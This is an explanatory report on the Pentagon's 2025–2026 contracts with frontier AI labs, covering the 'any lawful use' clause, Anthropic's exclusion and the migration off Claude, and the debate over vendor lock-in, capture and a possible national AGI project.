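# Pentagon contracts with frontier AI labs and the dispute over vendor lock-in

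## What the Pentagon has bought from the frontier labs

On 14 July 2025 the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four of the frontier labs that build the most capable general AI models. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The CDAO said the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). An agentic system carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database and then filing a request, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text.

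Since then the Pentagon has brought commercial models onto its classified networks, opened others to about three million staff, and broken with one of the four suppliers. The purchases have also started an argument about vendor lock-in, a buyer's inability to leave a supplier without large cost, delay or loss of capability. Some critics fear a worse outcome, capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it is meant to direct or oversee. One route to capture is the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies that government regulates or buys from. The stakes would be higher if Washington ever started a national project, a government-led programme to build very advanced AI, often compared to the Manhattan Project. The companies already working inside the Pentagon would be well placed to steer it.

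### The prototype agreements of 2025

OpenAI's agreement came a month before the others. On 16 June 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched "OpenAI for Government", which put its existing work for NASA, the Treasury, the national laboratories and other public bodies under one name, and presented a pilot with CDAO as the programme's first partnership. The company's examples were mostly administrative: health care for service members and their families, data on military purchasing, and cyber defence. The official description, reported in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), was wider and covered frontline warfighting as well as back-office work. OpenAI said every use had to comply with its usage policies, a kind of condition that the Pentagon set out to remove from its contracts seven months later.

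OpenAI's award is a prototype agreement, which procurement law calls an "other transaction". It lets the Pentagon buy a trial system outside most ordinary procurement rules and negotiate terms that a standard contract would fix in advance. The system can move beyond the trial stage. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert to defence contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expected the Pentagon to rely more on such flexible instruments as it moves mature tools into programmes of record, the established lines of the defence budget.

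A contract ceiling is the most that the Pentagon can spend under an agreement, and actual spending may be far lower. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it committed only $1.9 million, under one per cent of the ceiling, for work due to run through July 2026, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon would spend that much only if CDAO exercised every option in every agreement, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. Even $800 million was small beside OpenAI's revenue, then running at $10 billion a year, and smaller still beside a Pentagon budget of roughly a trillion dollars. The headline sums are a poor measure of dependence in either direction, because even an inexpensive product can be hard to give up once people have built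 their work around it.

For more than a year, the public knew little about what the companies had promised to deliver. In September 2026, The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that reporters had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Many of the pages were heavily redacted. The article describes agreements to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. All four agreements provide for repeated refinement of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

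According to the papers, the labs agreed to supply their best language models, brief officials on how well the models perform and where the technology is heading, and give training seminars. Their engineers and policy experts would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real-world scenarios. They would also forecast the risks of coming models and advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. In exchange, the labs could receive test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and Pentagon plans for adopting AI. The Intercept found that later versions of the contracts added deliverables whose descriptions the government redacted, so the full scope of what the Pentagon ordered is still not public.

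### From trials to classified networks

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was the only one of the four labs with a model on the military's classified systems. Its model, Claude, was there through a partnership with Palantir, the data company behind the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform that runs language models. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available for unclassified work, with the companies' ordinary safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

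The Pentagon built a separate web portal, GenAI.mil, for everyday office work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, which the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) presented as the first of several models. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The portal is cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security grade for sensitive but unclassified information. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon.

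A month later the Pentagon changed its terms for buying AI. In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) committed itself to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases.

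Companies that license a language model usually have to follow the supplier's acceptable-use policy, which can forbid things that the law allows. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause removes those extra restrictions, so only the law limits how it uses the model. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* read this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that governs all military force, though the strategy did not expressly withdraw the Pentagon's older preference for meaningful human control. Holland & Knight warned contractors of tension between the clause and common commercial guardrails. Three days after signing the strategy, Hegseth announced that Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones.

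Anthropic would not accept the new terms in full. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in mid-February that the company still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was pressing all four labs for the same freedom, and officials argued that the military could not be expected to debate individual uses with a supplier. The clause hardly mattered for unclassified work, where one person told Axios that staff would mainly use the models to make PowerPoint slides. It did matter on classified networks, where Claude was the only frontier model. That probably helps explain why the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic first.

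On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. A supply-chain risk designation is a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier and restrict contractors' use of its products. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth's order went further and barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but allowed six months for a handover to another provider. The formal designation followed in early March.

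Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal for classified use. It said it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but it soon had to amend the agreement. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as conceding that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". An amendment in the contract papers, dated 27 February, provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff and allows them to go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

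The Pentagon widened its list of suppliers on 1 May 2026. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for classified data, and Impact Level 7, which extends to top secret material. The list includes Elon Musk's SpaceX but not his company xAI, which held the 2025 award.

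Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the eight companies as a mix of companies with proprietary models, open-source suppliers and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so the agreements do not provide eight interchangeable models. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish whether every company already had authority to deploy on the classified networks, and Pentagon spokespeople did not reply to its questions.

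In February the Pentagon announced a partnership to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, but staff could not use it until 31 August, when Grok also became available. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that both models are cleared for Impact Level 5 and that the dispute with Anthropic had ended the plan to add Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, also describes the August launch as the portal's expansion beyond Gemini. For almost nine months before that launch, GenAI.mil had offered only one company's models, although the Pentagon had advertised it as a platform for several frontier models.

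Usage still grew quickly. The portal passed one million unique users in its first two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The official figure was 1.3 million by 1 May. Michael put it at 1.5 million in June, in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), and a Department of War notice later that month gave a figure of more than 1.6 million. By the start of July it had reached almost 1.7 million, Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

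The official totals are cumulative, so a person who tried the portal once in December still counts. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited a top Pentagon official for the figure of more than two million users in a single week. That would be about two thirds of the three million eligible staff. It is harder to tell how much they rely on the portal. In May the Pentagon reported "tens of millions of prompts" from its 1.3 million users over five months, or between roughly fifteen and seventy prompts a person. That is light use on average, though some offices could be using it all day.

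### The position in December 2026

In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of 14 October, Bot Mutiny had seen neither a government response nor a ruling on the petition.

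The status of the original agreements is less certain. OpenAI's was due to run through July 2026, and no renewal, replacement or new award to a frontier lab was publicly known by early December. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because CDAO has previously changed these agreements through amendments that became public only after a lawsuit.

Prices are the largest gap in the public record. The Pentagon gave no values for the eight classified-network agreements when it announced them. When it announced Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, it gave no prices and did not say whether the money comes out of the 2025 ceilings. Those ceilings are public, as is the first $1.9 million committed to OpenAI, but the Pentagon has not disclosed how much it has since paid each of the four companies with 2025 agreements.

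## Three views of where the contracts lead

Writers who accept the same facts about these contracts disagree about where they will lead. Some critics expect the military to become dependent on a handful of companies. Pentagon officials say they are addressing that danger by signing contracts with more companies. Since the break with Anthropic, several legal and policy writers have worried more about the opposite danger, that the government will use its buying and legal powers to control the labs.

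### The critics: a military that rents its AI

The Pentagon mostly rents access to commercial AI. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argue that this gives it little ability to control or oversee the models, algorithms and data pipelines that guide its operations. They blame a change in defence policy that is much older than language models. During the Second World War, government planners dictated terms to industry, down to wages and the allocation of scarce materials. By the end of the 1970s the government was handing more technology development to contractors, and it later lost much of its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation, but after the Cold War the contractors consolidated into a few dominant firms and costs did not fall.

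Toh and Mullins's best example is the Maven Smart System. Google left the original Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. Taxpayers funded the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The labs' language models run inside it, so the Pentagon rents both the models and the platform. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, particularly the data systems. The government would still buy commercial technology, and they accept that the change would bring upfront costs and some inefficiency.

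Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, would rather change how the Pentagon buys. In December 2024 she and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill on competition in defence AI and cloud computing. In a press release quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, Warren complained that "all of our eggs are in one giant Silicon Valley basket". They reintroduced the bill in May 2025 with House sponsors from both parties, her office announced in *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025).

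The bill would apply to cloud, data and foundation-model companies with Pentagon contracts of $50 million or more a year. According to her office's summary, *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, the Pentagon would have to award such contracts competitively, keep exclusive rights to government data, and use several clouds unless that was infeasible or dangerous. It would also have to publish a report on market concentration every four years. The bill's reach would depend a good deal on how officials applied the threshold, because each of the 2025 agreements has a ceiling far above $50 million, but the first commitment to OpenAI was far below that amount.

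Less than seven weeks before the Pentagon announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Warren sent Hegseth a letter asking how he planned to prevent lock-in. She cited new White House guidance for agencies on avoiding costly dependence on a single vendor, according to her office's *Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting* (2025). The guidance exempts national security systems, a gap her bill would fill.

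The most ambitious remedy came before any of the contracts. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) warned against relying on "national champions", dominant companies that the government counts on to beat China and therefore hesitates to regulate. A sole supplier can raise its prices, demand concessions, or withhold its product because its leaders disagree with government policy. As an example of the last risk, the paper cites Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite service during the war in Ukraine.

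Sitaraman and Pascal call their answer "public AI". The government would build its own data centres, cloud services and models, and hire the people to run them. It would also regulate private industry as it has long regulated utilities. American law once barred railroads from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, and Sitaraman and Pascal would put similar barriers between chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. In their view, even a public model that only the government used would help, because companies would know that the government could do the work itself. They found existing public efforts too small and too dependent on industry. The Pentagon's AI development platform, for example, launched in 2021, ran on a private cloud, and a contractor built and operated it.

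### From dependence to a captured national project

Warren, Toh and Mullins warn about dependence. Sitaraman and Pascal go somewhat further. They would want public employees in a classified facility to be the first to encounter superintelligence, if it ever appears, because company engineers would be under commercial pressure to release it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, accuses AI companies of invoking the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme to win unconditional government support and to make any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic. But its complaint is about rhetoric and subsidies. The idea that the Pentagon's contracts could lead to a captured national project is an extrapolation from what these critics say, and it requires several steps.

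One view starts from how few companies have both a leading model and staff cleared to use it on classified systems. With every month of classified work, those companies learn more about what the military needs, and a newcomer cannot learn this from outside.

Meanwhile, the government loses the ability to judge what it is buying. Sitaraman and Pascal draw on research by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who found that agencies lose knowledge and talented people when they outsource. An agency without its own experts cannot easily tell whether a proposal is sound or a price is fair, so it asks the contractors. Under the 2025 agreements, the labs already forecast the risks of future models and advise the Pentagon on AI strategy. Political donations may make officials even less willing to challenge the contractors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes AI-related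 defence contractors as generous donors to elected officials.

Then an alarming event, perhaps a Chinese breakthrough, leads the government to launch a national project in a hurry. Only the existing suppliers have the models, computing power and cleared staff to begin at once, so they can bargain over who owns the results, which safety rules apply and whether competitors may join. The officials they bargain with have relied on the companies' advice for years, and the companies would largely design a project that the public pays for.

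Two proposals from 2024 show how large the companies' role might be. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) the first of its 32 recommendations that year. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. Its *2024 Executive Summary* asks Congress to provide multiyear contracting authority and funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies", and to direct the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue.

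The recommendation leaves open who would own the resulting system. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission saw public-private partnerships as key but offered no specific investment strategy. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who defended the idea to Reuters, was then a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered his view mainly as a forecast. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, and the Pentagon might work with the labs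 much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but he did not expect literal nationalization.

Aschenbrenner wanted the government in charge because he feared Chinese espionage and chief executives powerful enough to overthrow the state. The comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin is less reassuring after reading Toh and Mullins, whose main example of what went wrong is the consolidated defence industry. Sitaraman's later work distinguishes "state-corporate fusion" from genuine public options, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*. Aschenbrenner's joint venture looks much more like fusion than a public option.

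Neither proposal had led to a publicly known AGI project by early December 2026, though Aschenbrenner's forecast still has time to come true. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supported the idea, citing the threat of espionage to argue for deeper government involvement and judging that China had almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and former CDAO head Martell (2025) instead preferred a broader effort like the Apollo programme. In September 2026, Gibbons was still objecting in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies were leading AI policy astray. That month the research organisation RAND recommended a "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 473*.

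The nearest thing to a national project so far is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, although 157 companies take part and large technology firms have promised computing power and money. The federal government can therefore run a big AI programme mainly through public institutions, but companies have most of the expertise needed to build a frontier model.

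### The Pentagon: safety in numbers

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, agrees with part of the critics' argument. In May 2026 he told a conference that the department had relied on one AI vendor, Anthropic, and could not easily add other models because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* quotes him as promising that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model". His solution was the eight agreements announced that month.

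Rand Waldron, an executive at Oracle, one of the eight companies, said defence officials were asking cloud companies to make their systems connect with one another because the best model today may not be the best in six months. He also expected different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code, managing supplies or choosing targets. He said the Pentagon wanted "to replace Anthropic with four model providers".

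On this view, competition protects the Pentagon from capture as well as from high prices. If one lab charges too much, falls behind or refuses a task, the Pentagon gives the work to another. A lab that knows this has little reason to make excessive demands. The same would hold for a national project, because a government with several qualified suppliers could make them bid against each other and would not need to build the programme around any one of them.

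Supporters of buying commercial models rather than building them in-house argue that the companies are ahead and likely to stay there. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) points out that commercial industry has mostly funded and advanced AI for civilian uses, whereas earlier military technologies grew out of federal spending and military needs. The Pentagon therefore has to attract companies that have plenty of other customers. Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they liked the Pentagon as a customer despite its procurement rules. Prototype agreements suit them because they wanted quick, negotiated contracts that could change as the work went on.

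Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, replied to Sitaraman and Pascal in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He complained that papers on government AI often describe the industry as it stood six months earlier, which seems recent to officials but very old to the companies. A government lab would also fall behind, and it would have to compete for scarce engineers. Money would be another obstacle, and Sitaraman and Pascal themselves doubted that the $455 million requested for an Energy Department AI programme would cover its aims. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so a government model that lagged by a year would be a poor substitute.

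Michael also argues from urgency. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports his view that the military has long used too little AI and must now spread it quickly through the whole workforce. Annett and Giordano, both at the National Defense University, are more cautious. They warn that haste can displace careful evaluation and that AI brings "systemic dependencies" on data, models and infrastructure, but they do not suggest that the companies will capture the Pentagon.

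Sitaraman and Pascal dispute the economics behind this confidence in industry. They argue that the inventive research of Bell Labs, which defenders of large technology companies like to cite, doesn't justify leaving dominant companies alone, because the government heavily regulated the lab's parent, the telephone monopoly AT&T. The Pentagon can partly answer this objection, since Michael's case relies on rivalry between companies, not monopoly.

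The Pentagon's supporters also make a democratic argument, which may be their strongest. Michael has said that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* wants companies to lead innovation but not to have "private sovereignty" over national defence. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) uses the labs' own language against them. Anthropic and others spent years comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and if the comparison is right, an elected government has the stronger claim to control it. On this view, the "any lawful use" clause itself protects against capture, because it stops suppliers from setting military policy through their terms of service.

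### The state as the greater danger

Because of the events of 27 February 2026, other writers concluded that it was the labs that needed protection. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations called Hegseth's order against Anthropic a power play aimed at destroying the company. Her main argument, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, is about what a government contract is worth.

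OpenAI could end its contract if the government broke the limits the company says it negotiated, but Duffy saw no other way for it to enforce them. Anthropic had also assumed it was free to leave, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help move the military's work to another provider. The government responded with a ban and a supply-chain-risk designation. If leaving brings that kind of punishment, Duffy reasons, the limits in every military AI contract depend entirely on the government's willingness to respect them.

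Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called the punishment, a ban on dealings with all military contractors, a "death sentence" for any company that relies on Amazon's cloud, NVIDIA's chips and Microsoft's software. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "attempted corporate murder". A news brief, *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, also reports Ball's warning that the episode could have a chilling effect on the whole industry.

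During the dispute, Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and lets the president control the distribution of materials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that these powers might be enough to bring AGI development into a single project under direct government control.

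Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department official who specialises in technology law, told Politico that the confrontation could be a first step towards partial nationalization of the AI industry. In this view, too, the contracts lead to a national project, but the labs are forced to take part. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautions that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government may not need to own a company if it can dictate terms to it.

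These writers have reason to distrust the Pentagon's remedy, because having several suppliers makes each one easier to punish. OpenAI announced its own classified deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Public AI would not reassure them much either, since a government with its own frontier model would no longer need any company's consent. Sitaraman and Pascal, who saw some of this problem, acknowledged the government's record of spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk, and asked for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of any public system.

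Duffy agrees with Michael on one important point, that a company's terms of service should not decide how the military uses AI. She wants Congress to decide. Lawmakers could make clear that powers meant for use against foreign adversaries do not extend to political retaliation against American companies, and they could investigate how the Pentagon uses AI in war. When she wrote, Congress had done little beyond a letter in which four senators asked the two sides to keep talking. She criticised the other defence contractors just as strongly for their silence, which she expected to help create a precedent that the government would later use against them.

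She also thinks intimidation will drive customers away from American companies. These companies attract customers partly because they are independent of the government, and cheap Chinese models are gaining on them. In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally for keeping AGI development in companies that are open to international investors and subject to government regulation. He sees this as a reason to resist nationalization.

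Much of this disagreement is about facts. The critics who warn of a captured project assume that the Pentagon cannot easily leave its suppliers, while Michael's plan depends on its being able to. Duffy and Ball worry more about what happens to a company that says no. The views therefore differ on whether the Pentagon can change suppliers at a cost it will accept, and on whether the labs or the government have more power when they disagree.

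## Can the Pentagon change suppliers?

The Pentagon has already replaced one supplier. It says it took about seven months to move its classified work from Anthropic's Claude to other companies' models. Whether it could replace another supplier as quickly depends on what that supplier provides. A military AI tool combines several products, and each has its own switching cost (the money, time and performance lost in changing suppliers).

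### How lock-in builds up

The model is probably the easiest part to replace. The leading language models all accept prompts (instructions) in ordinary English, so a prompt written for one will usually work to some degree on another. Getting the same quality takes longer. Developers adjust their prompts until one particular model behaves as they want, sometimes train it further on their own examples, and then test it for mistakes. A new model makes different mistakes, so they have to repeat much of this work. Replacing the model in an agent takes more work, because an agent acts in many steps and an error at one step can ruin the rest.

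According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Palantir's Maven Smart System used prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir therefore had to rebuild parts of its own software as well as connect a different model.

Security approval adds delay because a model for secret work has to run in a data centre with the right clearance, and officials must certify any new system before the military can use it on a classified network. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Air Force Times, cites an estimate by Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Changing the underlying cloud provider can also be hard, because programmers write software around one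 provider's databases and security tools. Toh and Mullins point to a custom Navy cloud that could not be moved off Microsoft's Azure without a rebuild.

The platform connects the model to the data. Maven holds information from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, along with the tools that turn it into recommendations for commanders. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir was also the Pentagon's main channel to Claude. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told the magazine, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models). To replace the platform, the Pentagon would have to move the data, reconnect the sources, reset access permissions, and retrain people who use the system in live operations.

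Intellectual property is an older source of lock-in. The Pentagon usually negotiates for rights to the technical data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train people on it. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that those rights do not usually extend to upgrades, so the original manufacturer tends to get that work even when the Pentagon would like others to bid. He quotes a 2006 report in which GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that a lack of data rights had limited the military's plans for maintaining aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help its contracting officers secure better rights in AI systems.

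That guide is of limited help when the Pentagon rents a model. In its recent study of AI purchases, GAO distinguishes between buying AI as a product, such as software, and buying it as a service, where the vendor provides outputs on an ongoing basis. A customer that buys the service never holds the model, so it can't upgrade the model itself or keep it when the contract ends. It can keep its own data, prompts and tests if the contract includes that right.

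Staff who are used to a tool and like it can also delay a change of supplier for months, although retraining them costs less than a new data platform. One IT contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the order to remove Claude because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

Procurement law can turn a small trial into a long commitment. Under section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, which governs prototype agreements, the Pentagon can give a company a follow-on production contract without a new competition if it used competitive procedures to choose the prototype's participants and the company completed the project successfully. This saves the Pentagon from repeating a competition whose winner has already shown that its product works. But the production contract may be worth far more than the trial the companies competed for, and by then the winner has spent months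 learning the job. OpenAI's 2025 award is a prototype agreement, so it could lead to a production contract this way if the conditions are met. GAO found that agencies had used agreements outside the ordinary acquisition rules to develop their more advanced AI capabilities, which probably have the fewest alternatives.

### Removing Claude

In mid-February, before the ban, a senior Pentagon official predicted that disentangling the military from Anthropic would be very painful, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Hegseth allowed six months for the handover, until around the start of September.

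Reports from March suggest the official was right. Reuters described staff who had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. Several people considered Claude better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows.

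The slow start probably overstates how hard it was to remove Claude, because people who expected the ban to end had little reason to hurry. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that Anthropic and the government would settle. Contractors were asking whether to move quickly to another lab or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

Some parts of the military moved faster than others. The Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude within Maven, its director of Project Dynamis said in Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove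 all Anthropic products by 1 September, before the Pentagon's deadline, TechNews reported in July in *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

On 10 September Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He told reporters including Vincent that the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" and that he expected to finish the rest by the end of the month. He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or the volume of work, and the remaining tenth could include some of the hardest cases.

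A month later, on 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). The Pentagon was also no longer using Claude, according to press reports that month. The migration therefore seems to have finished about a month late but well within Saunders's 12 to 18 months. However, most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in its success. Michael ordered the multi-supplier policy that the migration is supposed to vindicate, and Sankar's company did much of the work.

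On 26 October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove it from critical systems. The reports they cite for that struggle date from March, so they are weak evidence about the situation in October. Their doubt about whether the replacement is adequate is harder to answer.

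Michael says that Maven users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and find Grok much faster than either. He was passing on other people's opinions, and a newer ChatGPT may beat an older Claude because it is newer. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That comparison isn't evidence about the migration, because the official was complaining about GenAI.mil, which never offered Claude. The official blamed the platform's restrictions, which would slow Claude too: no way to connect other software to the models, no ability to build agents and no access to email.

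By early December, no one had published the cost of the migration or a test comparing Claude and its replacements on the same military tasks. Without such a test, "no operational impact" could mean that the new models are just as good, or that staff worked around their weaknesses.

The case shows that the Pentagon can replace a frontier model on its classified networks within months. This was easier because other labs wanted the work and the order came from the president and the defence secretary. One official said staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". A programme manager who only wanted a lower price could not count on the same effort. Michael's argument that competition will restrain the labs depends on suppliers believing that the Pentagon would also switch for ordinary commercial reasons, and the removal of Claude is weaker evidence for that.

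### Palantir's position

Palantir came out of the dispute more secure. On 23 March, while staff were still removing Claude, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was making Maven a programme of record, which makes it easier to adopt across the military. Reuters put the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies at more than $1 billion. Each lab's 2025 agreement was capped at $200 million.

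On 12 March, Karp said Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic and would probably be integrated with other models in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). By October, Sankar said, people building applications on the platform could choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. He credited Palantir's commercial growth to this freedom to switch models.

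Easy switching between models benefits both the Pentagon and Palantir. If several labs can do the same job, each has less power to raise its price, and Palantir, which connects their models to the data, becomes harder to do without. Toh and Mullins call data "the new dependency" for this reason. The Pentagon has not tried to remove Palantir, so nobody knows how long that would take. Since Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven just to change the model, replacing Maven would presumably take much longer. On this evidence, the Pentagon is more locked in to the platform, and perhaps to the cloud, than to the model.

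### How many alternatives are left

Only three of the eight companies that signed classified-network agreements in May 2026 build leading frontier models: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which gained Grok when it merged with xAI in February 2026. NVIDIA mainly makes chips but also publishes the Nemotron models. Reflection is a start-up that builds open-weight models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide computing to run other companies' models, although Microsoft and Amazon also train some of their own.

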